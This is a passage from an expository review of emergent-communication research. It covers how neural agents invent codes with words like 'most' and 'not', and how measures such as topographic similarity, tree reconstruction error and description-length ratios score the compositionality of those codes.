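In the left-hand code, *a* means size, *b* lightness, *c* least and *d* most. In the right-hand code, *a* marks the low end of a scale and *b* the high end, but no signal means size or lightness. The signal *c* is used for both the smallest circle and the lightest circle, so the receiver needs both signals to work out which scale matters. This code has the same structure as the untidy code for coloured shapes, with low and high in place of blue and red, and size and lightness in place of circle and square.

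Steinert-Threlkeld suggests a reason for these codes. The largest and smallest circles are usually further apart in the space of possible objects than, say, the largest and the lightest. Giving them messages with nothing in common may help the receiver tell them apart.

Even the left-hand code can be described as intersective if we let signals apply to a target together with its context. "Size" then applies whenever the target stands out by its size, and "most" whenever it stands out by having the highest value. If each object stands out on only one dimension, as in the example with four circles, both signals apply exactly when the target is the largest object.

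This description fails for objects that stand out in two ways. A circle that is both the smallest and the lightest stands out by its size and has the highest value for lightness, but it isn't the largest. An intersecting receiver given "size, most" could pick it by mistake. The attentional receiver can avoid this mistake because it has already discarded the information about lightness when it reads the second signal. Its composition is therefore non-intersective, but we know this from how Steinert-Threlkeld built the receiver and not from the code that the players developed.

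He acknowledges that the model builds in the grammatical roles of the two signals, so the players didn't have to discover that one names a scale and the other operates on it, or which comes first. But they learned which signal stands for which dimension, and which one means "most". That is more than the players of the negation game had to learn about their sign, because nobody gave these networks a ready-made "most" operation to choose from a list.

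The basic receiver is a useful control because it played the same game with the same sets of signals but without the two-step procedure. It succeeded slightly more often, and its codes had no function words. A changing context therefore creates a use for words like "most" but doesn't make them more rewarding than the alternatives. In this experiment, non-intersective composition appeared only when the receiver had a built-in procedure suited to it.

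Steinert-Threlkeld hopes that the two roles could develop without this help in a more general model, where players send arbitrary sequences and are penalized for long messages and large vocabularies. He leaves open which penalties and learning biases would be needed, and whether the same ones would work for every kind of non-intersective composition.

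## How compositionality is measured and what the measures miss

Steinert-Threlkeld found the function words in the Extremity Game by looking at which signals his networks sent for which targets. This works for a few small codes, but researchers who train hundreds of networks need a score that a computer can calculate. Korbak and colleagues suspect that non-intersective composition has received little attention partly because nobody could measure progress towards it. They tested whether any of seven measures could detect it.

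All seven measures compare a code with the researcher's existing description of the objects, such as a list of each object's colour and shape. Two codes for the four coloured shapes show how the measures work. The tidy code uses *ac* for the blue circle, *ad* for the blue square, *bc* for the red circle and *bd* for the red square. The swapped code exchanges the last two messages, so the red circle is *bd* and the red square is *bc*.

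### Seven ways to score a code

Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed topographic similarity in 2006, and Peters and colleagues describe it as widely used. It measures whether similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, we count the attributes in which they differ and the edits needed to turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two counts across all pairs, from −1 to 1.

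| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Edits, tidy code | Edits, swapped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, red square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| blue square, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| blue square, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tidy code scores 1 because its column matches the distances between objects exactly. The swapped code gets four of the six pairs wrong and scores −0.5. Of the 24 perfect codes for these objects, the eight tidy ones score 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so the average is zero. The swapped code therefore scores below the average for a perfect code picked at random, even though its first signal always gives the colour.

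Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, wanted measures that look for a particular kind of structure. Their positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message gives information about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

Here L is the message length and sⱼ is the signal in position j. The mutual information I(sⱼ; a) is the number of bits the signal carries about attribute a, and it is highest for a₁ and second highest for a₂. Dividing by the signal's entropy H(sⱼ), the total number of bits it carries, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

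In the tidy code, the first signal carries one bit, all of it about colour, so the first position scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The second position does the same for shape and also scores 1, so the whole code scores 1. In the swapped code, *c* goes with one blue and one red object, and with one circle and one square. Alone, *c* gives no information about either attribute, so the second position scores 0 and the whole code scores 0.5.

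Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces the signal in each position with how many times each symbol occurs anywhere in the message. It suits codes where order doesn't matter, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". Our two codes again score 1 and 0.5.

These measures can give the same code very different scores. Chaabouni and colleagues built a code in which the first two symbols together give one attribute and the third symbol gives the other. It scores 1 on positional disentanglement, 0.82 on topographic similarity and only 0.42 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement. Another of their codes, in which each value has its own symbol but the symbols move around within the message, scores 0.43 on positional disentanglement and 1 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement. Across the codes that their networks invented, the correlation between topographic similarity and positional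 disentanglement was 0.08. Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement also fell as the number of available messages rose, although a measure of structure shouldn't depend much on the size of the channel.

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, measure context independence, or whether a signal keeps its meaning whatever accompanies it. For each value c, such as "blue", they find the signal v that most strongly indicates it, and then average this product over all the values:

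p(v | c) × p(c | v)

The product is 1 only if the sender always uses v for c and never uses it for anything else. Bogin and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a word-alignment method from machine translation, but for a small code we can get them by counting. In the swapped code, "blue" and "red" each score 1, while "circle" and "square" each score 1/2 × 1/2, so the average is 0.625. Synonyms also lower the score. In one of their agents' codes, the symbol 8 always meant blue, but the agents sometimes used 9 for blue, and the code as a whole scored 0.74.

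The conflict count in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) is simpler. It assigns each position in the message to an attribute and takes each signal's most frequent value as its principal meaning. It then counts the exceptions, using the assignment that gives the fewest. The tidy code has no exceptions, while the swapped code has two because *c* and *d* each go with the wrong shape once. The count requires messages to have exactly as many signals as the objects have attributes.

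Tests of generalisation to held-out combinations examine the receiver instead of the code. The researcher withholds some combinations during training and then measures how often the receiver interprets their messages correctly. A receiver that has learned the other three messages of the tidy code can work out that *bd* means the red square. With the swapped code, it would probably take *bc* for a red circle, since *b* has meant red and *c* has occurred only with a circle.

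The last measure is tree reconstruction error (TRE), which Andreas based on Montague's condition, f((a, b)) = f(a) ∘ f(b). An invented code seldom satisfies this equation exactly, so Andreas asks how close it comes. A computer looks for a representation η of each part, such as blue or circle, that makes the combined representations resemble the real messages as closely as possible:

TRE = minimum over η of the average of δ(f(x), η₁ ∘ η₂)

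In this formula, x is an object whose parts have the representations η₁ and η₂, and δ is the distance between its real message and the reconstructed one. A perfectly compositional code has an error of zero. The researcher has to choose ∘ in advance, or at least limit the choice, because otherwise every code in which each object has its own description would have an error of zero.

Korbak and colleagues used linear composition, Aη₁ + Bη₂, where the computer also learns the matrices A and B. The result is a list of scores, one for each possible signal in each position, and each score is the sum of a contribution from the colour and one from the shape. A higher score makes a signal more probable. The distance δ is the cross-entropy, which is large if the real signals have low probabilities.

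For the tidy code, the error can come as close to zero as we like, because colour determines the first signal and shape determines the second. For the swapped code, no contributions can favour *c* for both the blue circle and the red square while favouring *d* for the other two objects. The best reconstruction gives *c* and *d* equal probability, which produces an error of one bit per message.

| Measure | Tidy code | Swapped code |
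|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context independence | 1 | 0.625 |
| Conflict count (lower is better) | 0 | 2 |
| TRE, linear composition (lower is better) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

### Nine codes made by hand

Korbak and colleagues applied the seven measures to nine codes for objects in 25 colours and 25 shapes. One code was trivial, six were meant to be non-trivial, and two had no compositional structure. The sample messages below come from smaller versions of these codes that they published.

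| Code | Sample message | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | blue circle: *hi* | one signal for the colour, one for the shape |
| Entangled | blue circle: *jd* | with colours and shapes numbered, the signals give colour − shape and colour + shape |
| Rotated | blue circle: *ef* | the signals give positions on axes turned by 45 degrees |
| Diagonal | blue circle: *jj* | the first signal gives colour + shape, the second picks one object with that total |
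| Order-sensitive | blue square: *dd* | *d* means blue in first position and square in second |
| Context-sensitive | blue square: *e*, *c* or *ec* | the sender names the colour, the shape or both, as the context requires |
| Negation | blue circle: *a!x* | *a* means blue, *x* means box and *!* means "not" |
| Holistic | blue circle: *hj* | each object has its own arbitrary pair of symbols |
| Random | blue circle: *eg* | the symbols are arbitrary, and two objects may share a message |

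The designs imitate features of human language. The diagonal code, for example, imitates phrases such as "low brightness" and "high contrast", in which one word gives an intensity and the other a property. The negation code needed a different set of objects, with only two shapes.

To measure generalisation, Korbak and colleagues trained a neural network on 80 per cent of the objects and tested it on the rest. They ran everything with five random seeds, and the scores barely varied between seeds.

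Nearly all the measures gave the trivial code a high score and the holistic and random codes low ones. Most also gave low scores to most of the six codes in between, and only TRE gave all six a good score. Topographic similarity, context independence, the conflict count and the two disentanglement measures detected only the simplest cases, such as negation and order-sensitivity. The conflict count is undefined for the negation and context-sensitive codes because their messages have the wrong length. Generalisation was low for every non-trivial code except the order-sensitive one.

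Korbak and colleagues suggest that the receiver may have failed to generalise because it lacked the capacity for more complicated codes. For the negation code, a simpler possible explanation is a shortage of training data. With 25 colours and two shapes there are only 50 objects, so the network would have had 40 training examples instead of 500.

They conjecture that most measures fail because their designers assumed trivial compositionality was the standard form. Several of the designers have more or less said so. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge that natural languages also apply functions to arguments, but consider simple juxtaposition "adequate for the current state of affairs in language emergence research". Bogin and colleagues concede that natural language is not context-independent. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not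 tied to Compositionality*, call their definition naive because it fails when a complex meaning is more than a collection of simple ones.

### Are the six codes non-trivial?

Korbak and colleagues say that non-trivial composition means anything more complex than intersection. By that definition, at least five of the six codes have the wrong label.

The order-sensitive code is intersective if *d* counts as a different signal in each position. The context-sensitive code from the game about dogs and cats is also intersective, because the context only determines which signals the sender uses.

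The entangled code is intersective too, as Steinert-Threlkeld's theorem requires, and a little algebra modulo 5 confirms this for every message at once. Call the colour c, the shape s and the two signals u and v, so that u = c − s and v = c + s. Adding the signals gives 2c, and subtracting the first from the second gives 2s. Modulo 5, multiplying by 3 undoes multiplication by 2, because 3 × 2 = 6 = 1. Therefore

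c = 3(u + v) and s = 3(v − u)

Any pair of signals fixes one colour and one shape, so the set of objects for u and the set for v share exactly one member, which is the object the message refers to.

In the published sample, the rotated code is the entangled code with its signals renamed. The five objects whose entangled messages begin with *i* are the blue square, green circle, gold ellipse, yellow triangle and red rectangle, and the rotated messages for these same five objects begin with *d*. The other signals correspond in the same way, so the six codes have only five different structures. The theorem also covers the diagonal code, which likewise gives every object its own two-signal message.

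That leaves negation, the only one of the six with anything like a function word. But *!* only ever negates *x*, so it can mean "circle" if silence counts as a signal. A second word to negate would have made a better test. If *y* meant "large" and *!y* meant "small", *!* would have to mean "circle" before *x* and "small" before *y*. We could still call these homonyms, but negation would be the simpler description.

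### What TRE detected

Despite the criticism of the labels, the experiment still shows that most of the measures give low scores to codes that follow a strict rule, and small cases confirm this without simulation. In the entangled code with arithmetic modulo 5, each signal occurs once with every colour and once with every shape, so positional disentanglement is 0. Topographic similarity is −0.5, because changing only the colour of an object changes both signals. These measures detect naive compositionality, in which each signal stands for one value of one attribute, so a low score doesn't mean that a code lacks structure.

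The experiment does not support the stronger conclusion that TRE detects non-intersective composition. In the negation code, TRE takes the object's description, (blue, circle), and fits representations of "blue" and "circle" that can be combined to rebuild *a!x*. It never divides *!x* into a sign and a word. If the code had *qz* for circle instead of *!x*, TRE would be just as low. TRE could reflect the role of *!* only if the description included "not", as in (blue, (not, box)).

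TRE's good score for the entangled code also depends on a detail of the arithmetic. In the published sample, colours and shapes run from 0 to 4 but the arithmetic is modulo 10, so no two totals share a signal. Linear composition can then reproduce the code. For the second signal, we can give the candidate that stands for total k the score

2k × colour + 2k × shape − k²

This is highest when k equals colour + shape, and it is the sum of a contribution from the colour and one from the shape, as linear composition requires. A similar formula works for the differences.

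When the arithmetic is modulo 5, the totals wrap around and share signals, and linear composition fails completely:

1. For each object, the reconstruction gives a score to each of five candidate signals. Each score is the colour's contribution to that signal plus the shape's.
2. Each signal occurs once with every colour and once with every shape. If we add up the scores of the correct signals for all 25 objects, we therefore count every contribution exactly once.
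3. Now add up the average score of the five candidates for each object. A colour's contribution to a signal appears for five objects, each time divided by five, so it again counts once. The same is true of the shapes.
4. The totals are equal, so on average the correct signal scores no higher than the other candidates. The best reconstruction is a guess that is right one time in five.

Kharitonov and Baroni, who invented the entangled code, used a 31-value version that does wrap around, and it would score no better than chance on linear TRE. Linear TRE therefore detects regularity in more codes than the other measures do, but it can still score a code that follows a strict rule as if it were random.

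### Attributes chosen in advance

The measures also depend on the researcher's list of attributes. If we replace shape with the mixed split, which groups blue circles with red squares, the swapped code has one signal for each value. Its topographic similarity and positional disentanglement both rise to 1, and the tidy code now scores badly. Kuciński and colleagues conclude from an example with the same structure that a code is compositional only with respect to a particular set of features.

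Kharitonov and Baroni showed that the same holds for learning. They gave neural receivers ready-made messages in either a plain code or the entangled one and tested them on held-out combinations. When the task was to recover the two original attributes, receivers that had learned the plain code were right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the entangled code. When the task was to report their difference and sum, accuracy was 6 per cent with the plain code and 97 per cent with the entangled one. Both codes use the same set of messages, and which one is easier depends on the receiver's task.

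For colours and shapes, the usual list is still sensible if the aim is a code people can read. But the measures also miss structure that people recognise. Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, started with a code that joins one word for each attribute and changed it in various systematic ways. In one version, the value of the last attribute determines the order of the words, much as some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it. Another replaces each symbol with the running total of the symbols up to that point, wrapping back to the start when the total passes the last symbol.

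Both versions, the word-order code and the running-total code, scored low on topographic similarity, on the two disentanglement measures and on a form of TRE that allows only joining and rearranging. Yet people who learned the word-order code with abbreviated English words gave the right message for about 70 per cent of combinations they had not seen, compared with about 2 per cent for the running-total code. Neural networks learned both codes much faster than a holistic one. Compared with the original code, a two-layer sender network took 1.36 times as long to learn the word-order code, 4.6 times as long to learn the running-total code and more than 20 times as long to learn the holistic code.

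Perkins therefore distinguishes composition that people can use from composition that lets some learner generalise, and argues that existing measures are designed to capture the first kind. The word-order result suggests that they don't fully capture even that kind.

### Measures since 2020

Researchers have since proposed better ways to find words. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, pair each invented word with at most one human concept, such as "red" or "triangle". The weight of a pair is the number of times the word appeared in a message about that concept, and an algorithm finds the set of pairs with the greatest total weight. The score is

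CBM = total weight of the best pairs / Σᵢ max(mᵢ, lᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of words in message i and lᵢ is the number of concepts in the phrase it should express. The tidy code scores 8/8 = 1. In the swapped code, *a* goes with blue twice and *b* with red twice, but *c* and *d* can each match a shape only once, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75.

Unlike the older measures, this one produces a dictionary, which can help show what went wrong. In one game with 17 concepts, the networks identified the right objects 84 per cent of the time and the code scored 0.62. The sender used only 11 words, and the algorithm matched 10 of them to a concept. In a harder game with 50 concepts and phrases of up to four, the scores fell to 0.23 and 0.24, although accuracy was still 77 and 63 per cent.

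Carmeli and colleagues compare their method, Concept-Best-Matching, with adjusted mutual information, which measures how well whole messages predict whole phrases, corrected for chance. A holistic code with a fixed message for every phrase can get a perfect score on adjusted mutual information, so a high score doesn't show that messages have meaningful parts. Concept-Best-Matching matches individual words to concepts, but Carmeli and colleagues tested it only on conjunctions such as "red triangle". If a researcher listed "not" as a concept, the algorithm could match a word to it because the two occur together, without checking whether the word reverses the meaning of its neighbour.

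Other researchers have tried to allow for the irregularities of human languages. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) notes that topographic similarity can be low for a compositional code that has synonyms, homonyms or free word order, so it adds a separate score for each, using measures that Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith proposed in 2023. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) also reports these scores, and one for entanglement, but considers the kind of regularity they capture too narrow for its setting, where possible messages far outnumber situations.

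*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) introduces fused topographic similarity, a measure that allows one signal to express two attributes at once, much as the English ending "-s" in "walks" marks person, number and tense together. It treats each pair of attributes in turn as a single attribute and keeps the highest score. This would detect a code that has one signal for each combination of colour and size and another for shape. But the measure still compares distances, and would not detect a signal that modifies the meaning of another.

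The older assumptions remain in use. *CtD* (2026) evaluates its agents with five measures, including adjusted mutual information, both kinds of disentanglement and Concept-Best-Matching. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) represents meanings and messages as strings of bits and looks for the one message bit that best predicts each meaning bit. Its score, 1 minus the average remaining uncertainty, would again be 1 for the tidy code and 0.5 for the swapped one.

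Some evidence suggests that these measures still track something useful. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) compared them with the quality of machine translations from invented codes into English and found signs of a connection between compositionality and ease of translation.

Peters and colleagues describe a different approach by Ueda and colleagues, which infers a categorial grammar from messages paired with their meanings. In such a grammar, some words act as functions that apply to others. In principle, it could have an entry for "not" that takes the meaning of the next word and returns its complement. This approach comes closer than TRE with a flat list of attributes to what Korbak and colleagues wanted to measure, because it assigns a role to each signal as well as to the object's colour and shape.

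## Which rules of combination should count as compositional

Montague's condition requires a fixed rule that yields the whole from its parts, but it allows any such rule, including a lookup table. In Korbak and colleagues' holistic code, the blue circle is *hj* and the blue square is *ia*. A table with an entry for every object ("*h* then *j*: blue circle; *i* then *a*: blue square" and so on) gives the meaning of each message from its two signals. By this standard, every code that gives different objects different messages is compositional, even a holistic one.

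Semanticists have known for decades that a language can fail to be compositional only if it has synonyms (Westerståhl, 1998, *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*). It fails when replacing an expression with a synonym changes the meaning of the larger phrase, so a language without synonyms is automatically compositional. This applies to many invented codes, because a perfect code with no spare messages has no synonyms.

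Zadrozny proved in *From compositional to systematic semantics* that any language can be made compositional by giving its words new meanings. One of his examples is "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. The new meaning of "high" is a list that gives a high wall for "wall" and the open sea for "seas". Westerståhl objects that such a construction removes the problem "for no interesting reason". Zadrozny concludes that a useful definition of compositionality has to restrict the rule of combination to some class of functions.

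Zadrozny uses numerals to show the effect of restricting the rules of combination. Someone who reads 123 from the left can multiply the value so far by ten and add the next digit. Someone who reads from the right has to put each new digit in front of a number, and Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the values of the digit and the number gives the correct result. If numerals can begin with zero, no other function of those values works either, because 5 and 05 have the same value but putting 1 in front of them gives 15 and 105.

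### Three composition functions for one measure

A code's tree reconstruction error (TRE) depends on which rules of combination the researcher allows. Besides the linear rule, Korbak and colleagues tried two others on their nine codes. Additive composition leaves out the matrices and adds a vector for the colour to a vector for the shape. Non-linear composition feeds both vectors into a neural network with 50 hidden units.

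The additive and linear rules gave similar results. The network reproduced even the random and holistic codes well, probably because it had enough capacity to memorise them. But it scored the context-sensitive code badly, even though that code follows a simple rule.

The swapped code for the four coloured shapes uses *ac* for the blue circle, *ad* for the blue square, *bd* for the red circle and *bc* for the red square. If we write 0 for blue and for circle, and 1 for red and for square, the second signal is *c* when the two numbers are equal and *d* when they differ. This is exclusive "or", which no additive or linear rule can reproduce. Freeborn's minimalist receiver can't learn "not" for the same reason. The contributions of the parts would have to add up to both more and less than zero.

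A network needs only two hidden units to reproduce the code. The first switches on if the object is red, square or both, and the second only if it is both. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first's gives 1 for the blue square and the red circle and 0 for the other two objects.

The linear rule therefore excludes lookup tables, but it also excludes a code in which *b* means red and reverses the shape word that follows. A large network allows both. A network with two hidden units might allow the reversal and exclude a long table, but the researcher would have to justify the number of units. Researchers have proposed three criteria for deciding which rules count as compositional: whether people can use the rule, whether it helps a learner generalise, and whether it has a short description.

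### What people can use

Perkins tested which composition functions people can use by paying online workers to play "Secret Spy Codes", a game in which they wrote codes for coloured shapes. The players could look up the codes for 22 of the 25 combinations but had to work out the other three. The plain code joined abbreviated English words, so a red circle was "redcir".

Besides the word-order and running-total codes, Perkins tested two other changes to the plain code. One rearranges the letters of every message in the same fixed way. The other, projection, turns a message into numbers, multiplies them by a fixed random matrix and reads off the highest-scoring letter in each position. Perkins also trained sender networks on larger codes, with five attributes of ten values each, and compared how long they took to learn each code. The table gives the results for two-layer networks:

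| Code | People: accuracy on withheld items | Feed-forward network: learning time | LSTM: learning time | Transformer: learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Word order depends on one value | 0.7 | 7 | 1.36 | 1.98 |
| Letters rearranged | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Projected | 0.04 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Running total | 0.02 | over 20 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Holistic | not tested | over 20 | over 20 | over 20 |

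Perkins claims that people readily understand the word-order code but networks learn it slowly. Only the feed-forward networks did learn it slowly. The LSTM and the transformer, which produce a message one symbol at a time, learned it at least as fast as the projected code and three to five times faster than the running-total code, which people could hardly use. On this evidence, the networks most common in language research partly match the human preference.

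The scores for people and networks also measure different things. People had to name combinations they had never seen, while Perkins counted how many training steps a network needed to get 80 per cent of the symbols right on its training data. If a network learns a code much faster than it learns a holistic code, it has presumably found some regularity, because an ordinary lookup table took about the same time to learn every code. But the learning times don't show how well the networks would handle new combinations.

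How well people can use a code depends on its vocabulary as well as its rule. When Perkins replaced the English abbreviations with invented two-letter words and used only nine combinations, accuracy on withheld items was 0.2 for the plain code and 0.06 for the word-order code. If these results determined which rules count as compositional, joining two unfamiliar words would barely qualify.

This criterion doesn't separate intersection from richer rules, since people understand both "blue circle" and "not a circle". The word-order code is intersective, because each word stands for the same value wherever it occurs. The criterion is also a poor starting point for explaining human language, because it assumes the preferences that need explaining.

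### What helps a learner generalise

Perkins uses "generalizable" compositionality to include any composition function that allows generalisation. This excludes lookup tables, which give no information about combinations they don't list. But whether a function allows generalisation depends on the learner.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) analyses kernel models, which keep their representation of the input fixed and learn only how to weight it. When that representation reflects the parts of the input, these models can only add up values for combinations that occurred in training. A model that was not trained on red squares must rely on what it learned about red things and squares separately.

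Suppose an additive sender has learned the messages for three of the coloured shapes but not the red square. If we write 0 for *c* and 1 for *d*, its estimate of the missing second signal is

red circle + blue square − blue circle

For the tidy code, in which *c* always means circle and *d* always means square, this gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the sender correctly chooses *d*. For the swapped code it gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the sender chooses *d* again, more strongly than before, but the correct word is *c*. A learner that expected red to reverse the shape word could get the right answer from the same three examples.

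Andreas tested the link between TRE and generalisation with 100 pairs of networks that communicated about pairs of objects, withholding a third of the combinations during training. Codes with a lower error had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new combinations, with a correlation of 0.50. But they also tended to earn lower rewards, largely because many were trivial. A code that uses the same message for everything is very easy to reconstruct. Two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on new combinations (0.61 and 0.59), so a low error isn't necessary for generalisation.

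A generalisation test could still distinguish intersection from negation if the researcher withheld the right messages. Suppose a receiver has learned that *x* means square, *!x* means circle and *y* means large, but has never received *!y*. When it receives *!y*, it should choose a large circle if it treats *!* as a word for circle, or something small if it treats *!* as negation. Withholding random combinations of colour and shape doesn't help, because when only one word is negated, the receiver never gets to apply negation to a new word.

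### What has a short description

A lookup table is a function, but it takes a lot of space to write down. Kolmogorov complexity is the standard way to make this precise. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y.

*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) compares codes by the number of bits needed to specify them. With m attributes of v values each, an arbitrary one-to-one code takes about log₂((vᵐ)!) bits, and a code with one position for each attribute takes about m log₂(v!) + log₂(m!) bits. For the four coloured shapes, the arbitrary code takes log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits and the code with one position per attribute takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For 25 colours and 25 shapes, the figures are about 4,909 bits and 168 bits. *Learning Dynamics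 of Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same comparison and reports that networks generally learn the simpler codes faster.

The entangled code, whose signals give colour − shape and colour + shape, also has a short description. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, numbering the colours, the shapes and the signals in each position takes at most about 335 bits, and the rule itself adds little. Description length therefore reflects a regularity that linear TRE does not detect at all when the arithmetic wraps around.

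Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, define compositionality as a ratio:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

Here Z is a collection of meanings, such as the patterns of activity that many pictures produce in a neural network, and W is a set of sentences that describe them. They assume that the shortest program for Z first produces the sentences and then turns them into meanings. K(Z) then has four parts:

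- K(p_w) is the complexity of the language, which they treat as a list of how probable each sentence is.
- K(W | p_w) is the number of bits needed to specify the actual sentences, given those probabilities.
- K(f) is the complexity of the semantics f, the rule that turns sentences into meanings.
- K(Z | W, f) is the number of bits needed to correct the rule's errors.

The denominator contains only the last two parts. The score is high when the meanings are varied but a short, accurate rule recovers them from the sentences. A lookup table scores low because it makes K(f) large, and a language with one message for everything scores low because K(Z) is small.

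For an invented code, W stands for the messages. Elmoznino and colleagues take K(Z) to be the number of objects times its logarithm. For 25 colours and 25 shapes, that is 625 × log₂ 625, or about 5,805 bits. With the description lengths above as rough denominators, the plain code scores about 34, the entangled code about 17 and the holistic code about 1.2. A score of 1, the minimum, means that the messages don't shorten the description of the objects at all.

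Elmoznino and colleagues compared their ratio with topographic similarity on artificial meanings that they generated by known rules, which let them calculate every term:

| Change | C(Z) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences | rises | falls |
| Larger vocabulary | rises sharply, then falls | falls |
| More numbers in each word's vector | falls | rises |
| Meanings belong to groups of words instead of single words | falls | falls |
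| More grammatical rules | falls | falls only loosely, with much noise |

"A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality" argues that its measure, C(Z), matches intuition in every case it considers. The intuitions are its authors' own, but some are hard to dispute. For example, a vocabulary of one word can't express any distinctions, so it shouldn't count as highly compositional, yet topographic similarity was highest for that vocabulary.

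The last row matters most for function words. In that test, each grammatical rule joins the vectors of two parts and applies its own transformation to the result, and every additional rule makes f longer. A language with both intersection and negation would therefore score lower than one with intersection alone, unless negation let it express enough extra meanings. The ratio ranks codes by degree, but it doesn't separate intersective from non-intersective composition, because a program that takes the complement of a set is about as short as one that intersects two sets.

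A preference for short descriptions can still favour a function word that applies to many others. In Steinert-Threlkeld's game with 16 situations, specifying a code with a separate signal for each situation takes log₂(16!), or about 44 bits. With eight signals and a negation sign, it takes 8 bits to specify which member of each pair of opposites gets the signal without negation, and 15 bits to assign the signals to the pairs. The total is 23 bits plus the length of the negation rule. With four situations, the saving is only 1.6 bits, which is probably less than the length of the rule. This fits his finding that the negation sign helped only when there were many situations, although his urn learners did not explicitly minimise description length.

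This saving depends entirely on knowing which situations are opposites. Sixteen situations can be divided into eight pairs in 2,027,025 ways, so specifying one division takes 21 bits, exactly as many as the sign saves. Any code with these messages is a negation code for some choice of opposites. Simplicity can therefore explain negation only if the world or the learner already supplies the opposites.

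Elmoznino and colleagues also applied the ratio to codes that networks invented while playing a game about objects with several attributes. Some networks trained in the ordinary way, while others used iterated learning, in which each new generation first trained on messages from the previous one. The codes scored 1, the minimum, without iterated learning and higher with it. Topographic similarity ranked the two conditions in the same order.

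Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues estimated the denominator with another network. This network receives the messages one at a time, predicts each object and is then trained on the correct answer. The sum of its prediction errors is the estimated description length. If a code follows a strict rule that the network doesn't learn, the estimated length is the same as for a lookup table. In practice, the score therefore depends on what one kind of learner can generalise, so a score of 1 is weaker evidence of an arbitrary code than the definition suggests.

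They used the same method on English picture captions and machine translations of them into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, using vectors from a language model as proxies for the meanings. The five languages had similar scores, with Japanese slightly higher. Topographic similarity was near zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese, a strange result for languages that are largely compositional. But the comparison assumes that the languages are equally expressive, and it gives no separate score for negation or quantifiers.

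*GlossoGen* (2026) applies description length to languages that large language model agents invent together. Another language model infers a grammar from the agents' messages and their discussions of how the language should work. The score is the number of bits needed to write down the grammar plus the number needed to encode the messages with it. The study reports that compression predicts the agents' success rate. The inferred grammar could contain function words, but the score doesn't show whether it does.

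### Structure that appears only in combination

A newer definition seems closer to the idea that one part can change what another contributes. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, measure the structure that appears only when we model parts together. For an object x with parts a and b, the amount is

C(a, b → x) = K(mₓ | mₐ, m_b)

where each m is the best model of that object or part, meaning the one that captures its regularities most economically. They explain the idea with computer programs. Suppose the same block of code occurs once in each of two files. Neither file alone justifies turning the block into a reusable function, but the two files together do. The score is near zero if both files already use the same functions, and also if the files have nothing in common.

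To test the definition, they searched for strings of 128 symbols that scored well at several scales, from short segments to the whole string. They compared these with strings selected only for total structure. The first group had more deeply nested patterns, although their grammars had fewer and shorter rules. In a similar experiment with images, the high-scoring pictures had recurring shapes and colours, while the others often consisted of unrelated bands.

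A purely intersective code can also produce this new structure, so it isn't the same as non-intersective composition. In a list of 25 blue objects with their messages in the plain code, each shape word occurs only once, so a separate dictionary of shape words saves nothing. If we add a list of 25 red objects, every shape word occurs twice, so the dictionary becomes worthwhile and the two lists together have new structure.

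The nearest equivalent in ordinary information theory is synergy, the information that two sources give together but neither gives alone. Synergy doesn't identify non-intersective composition either. In the swapped code, neither signal alone gives any information about shape, but the two together determine it. The code therefore has one bit of synergy, even though it is intersective according to Steinert-Threlkeld's theorem.

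Elmoznino and colleagues leave open how to divide an object into parts, and conjecture that the right division is the one with the highest total score. They tested the definition only on strings and images. A researcher applying it to an invented language would have to decide whether the parts are signals, messages or longer exchanges, and whether to include the objects the messages describe.

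## What neural agents invent for objects with attributes

Most of the invented codes that researchers have scored for compositionality come from one kind of experiment. A sender network describes an object with a few attributes, such as colour, shape and size, and a receiver network has to identify it. By the end of training, the networks nearly always succeed with the objects they trained on, but their codes seldom have a separate word for each attribute, as "blue circle" does. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what would change it.

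### Success without tidy codes

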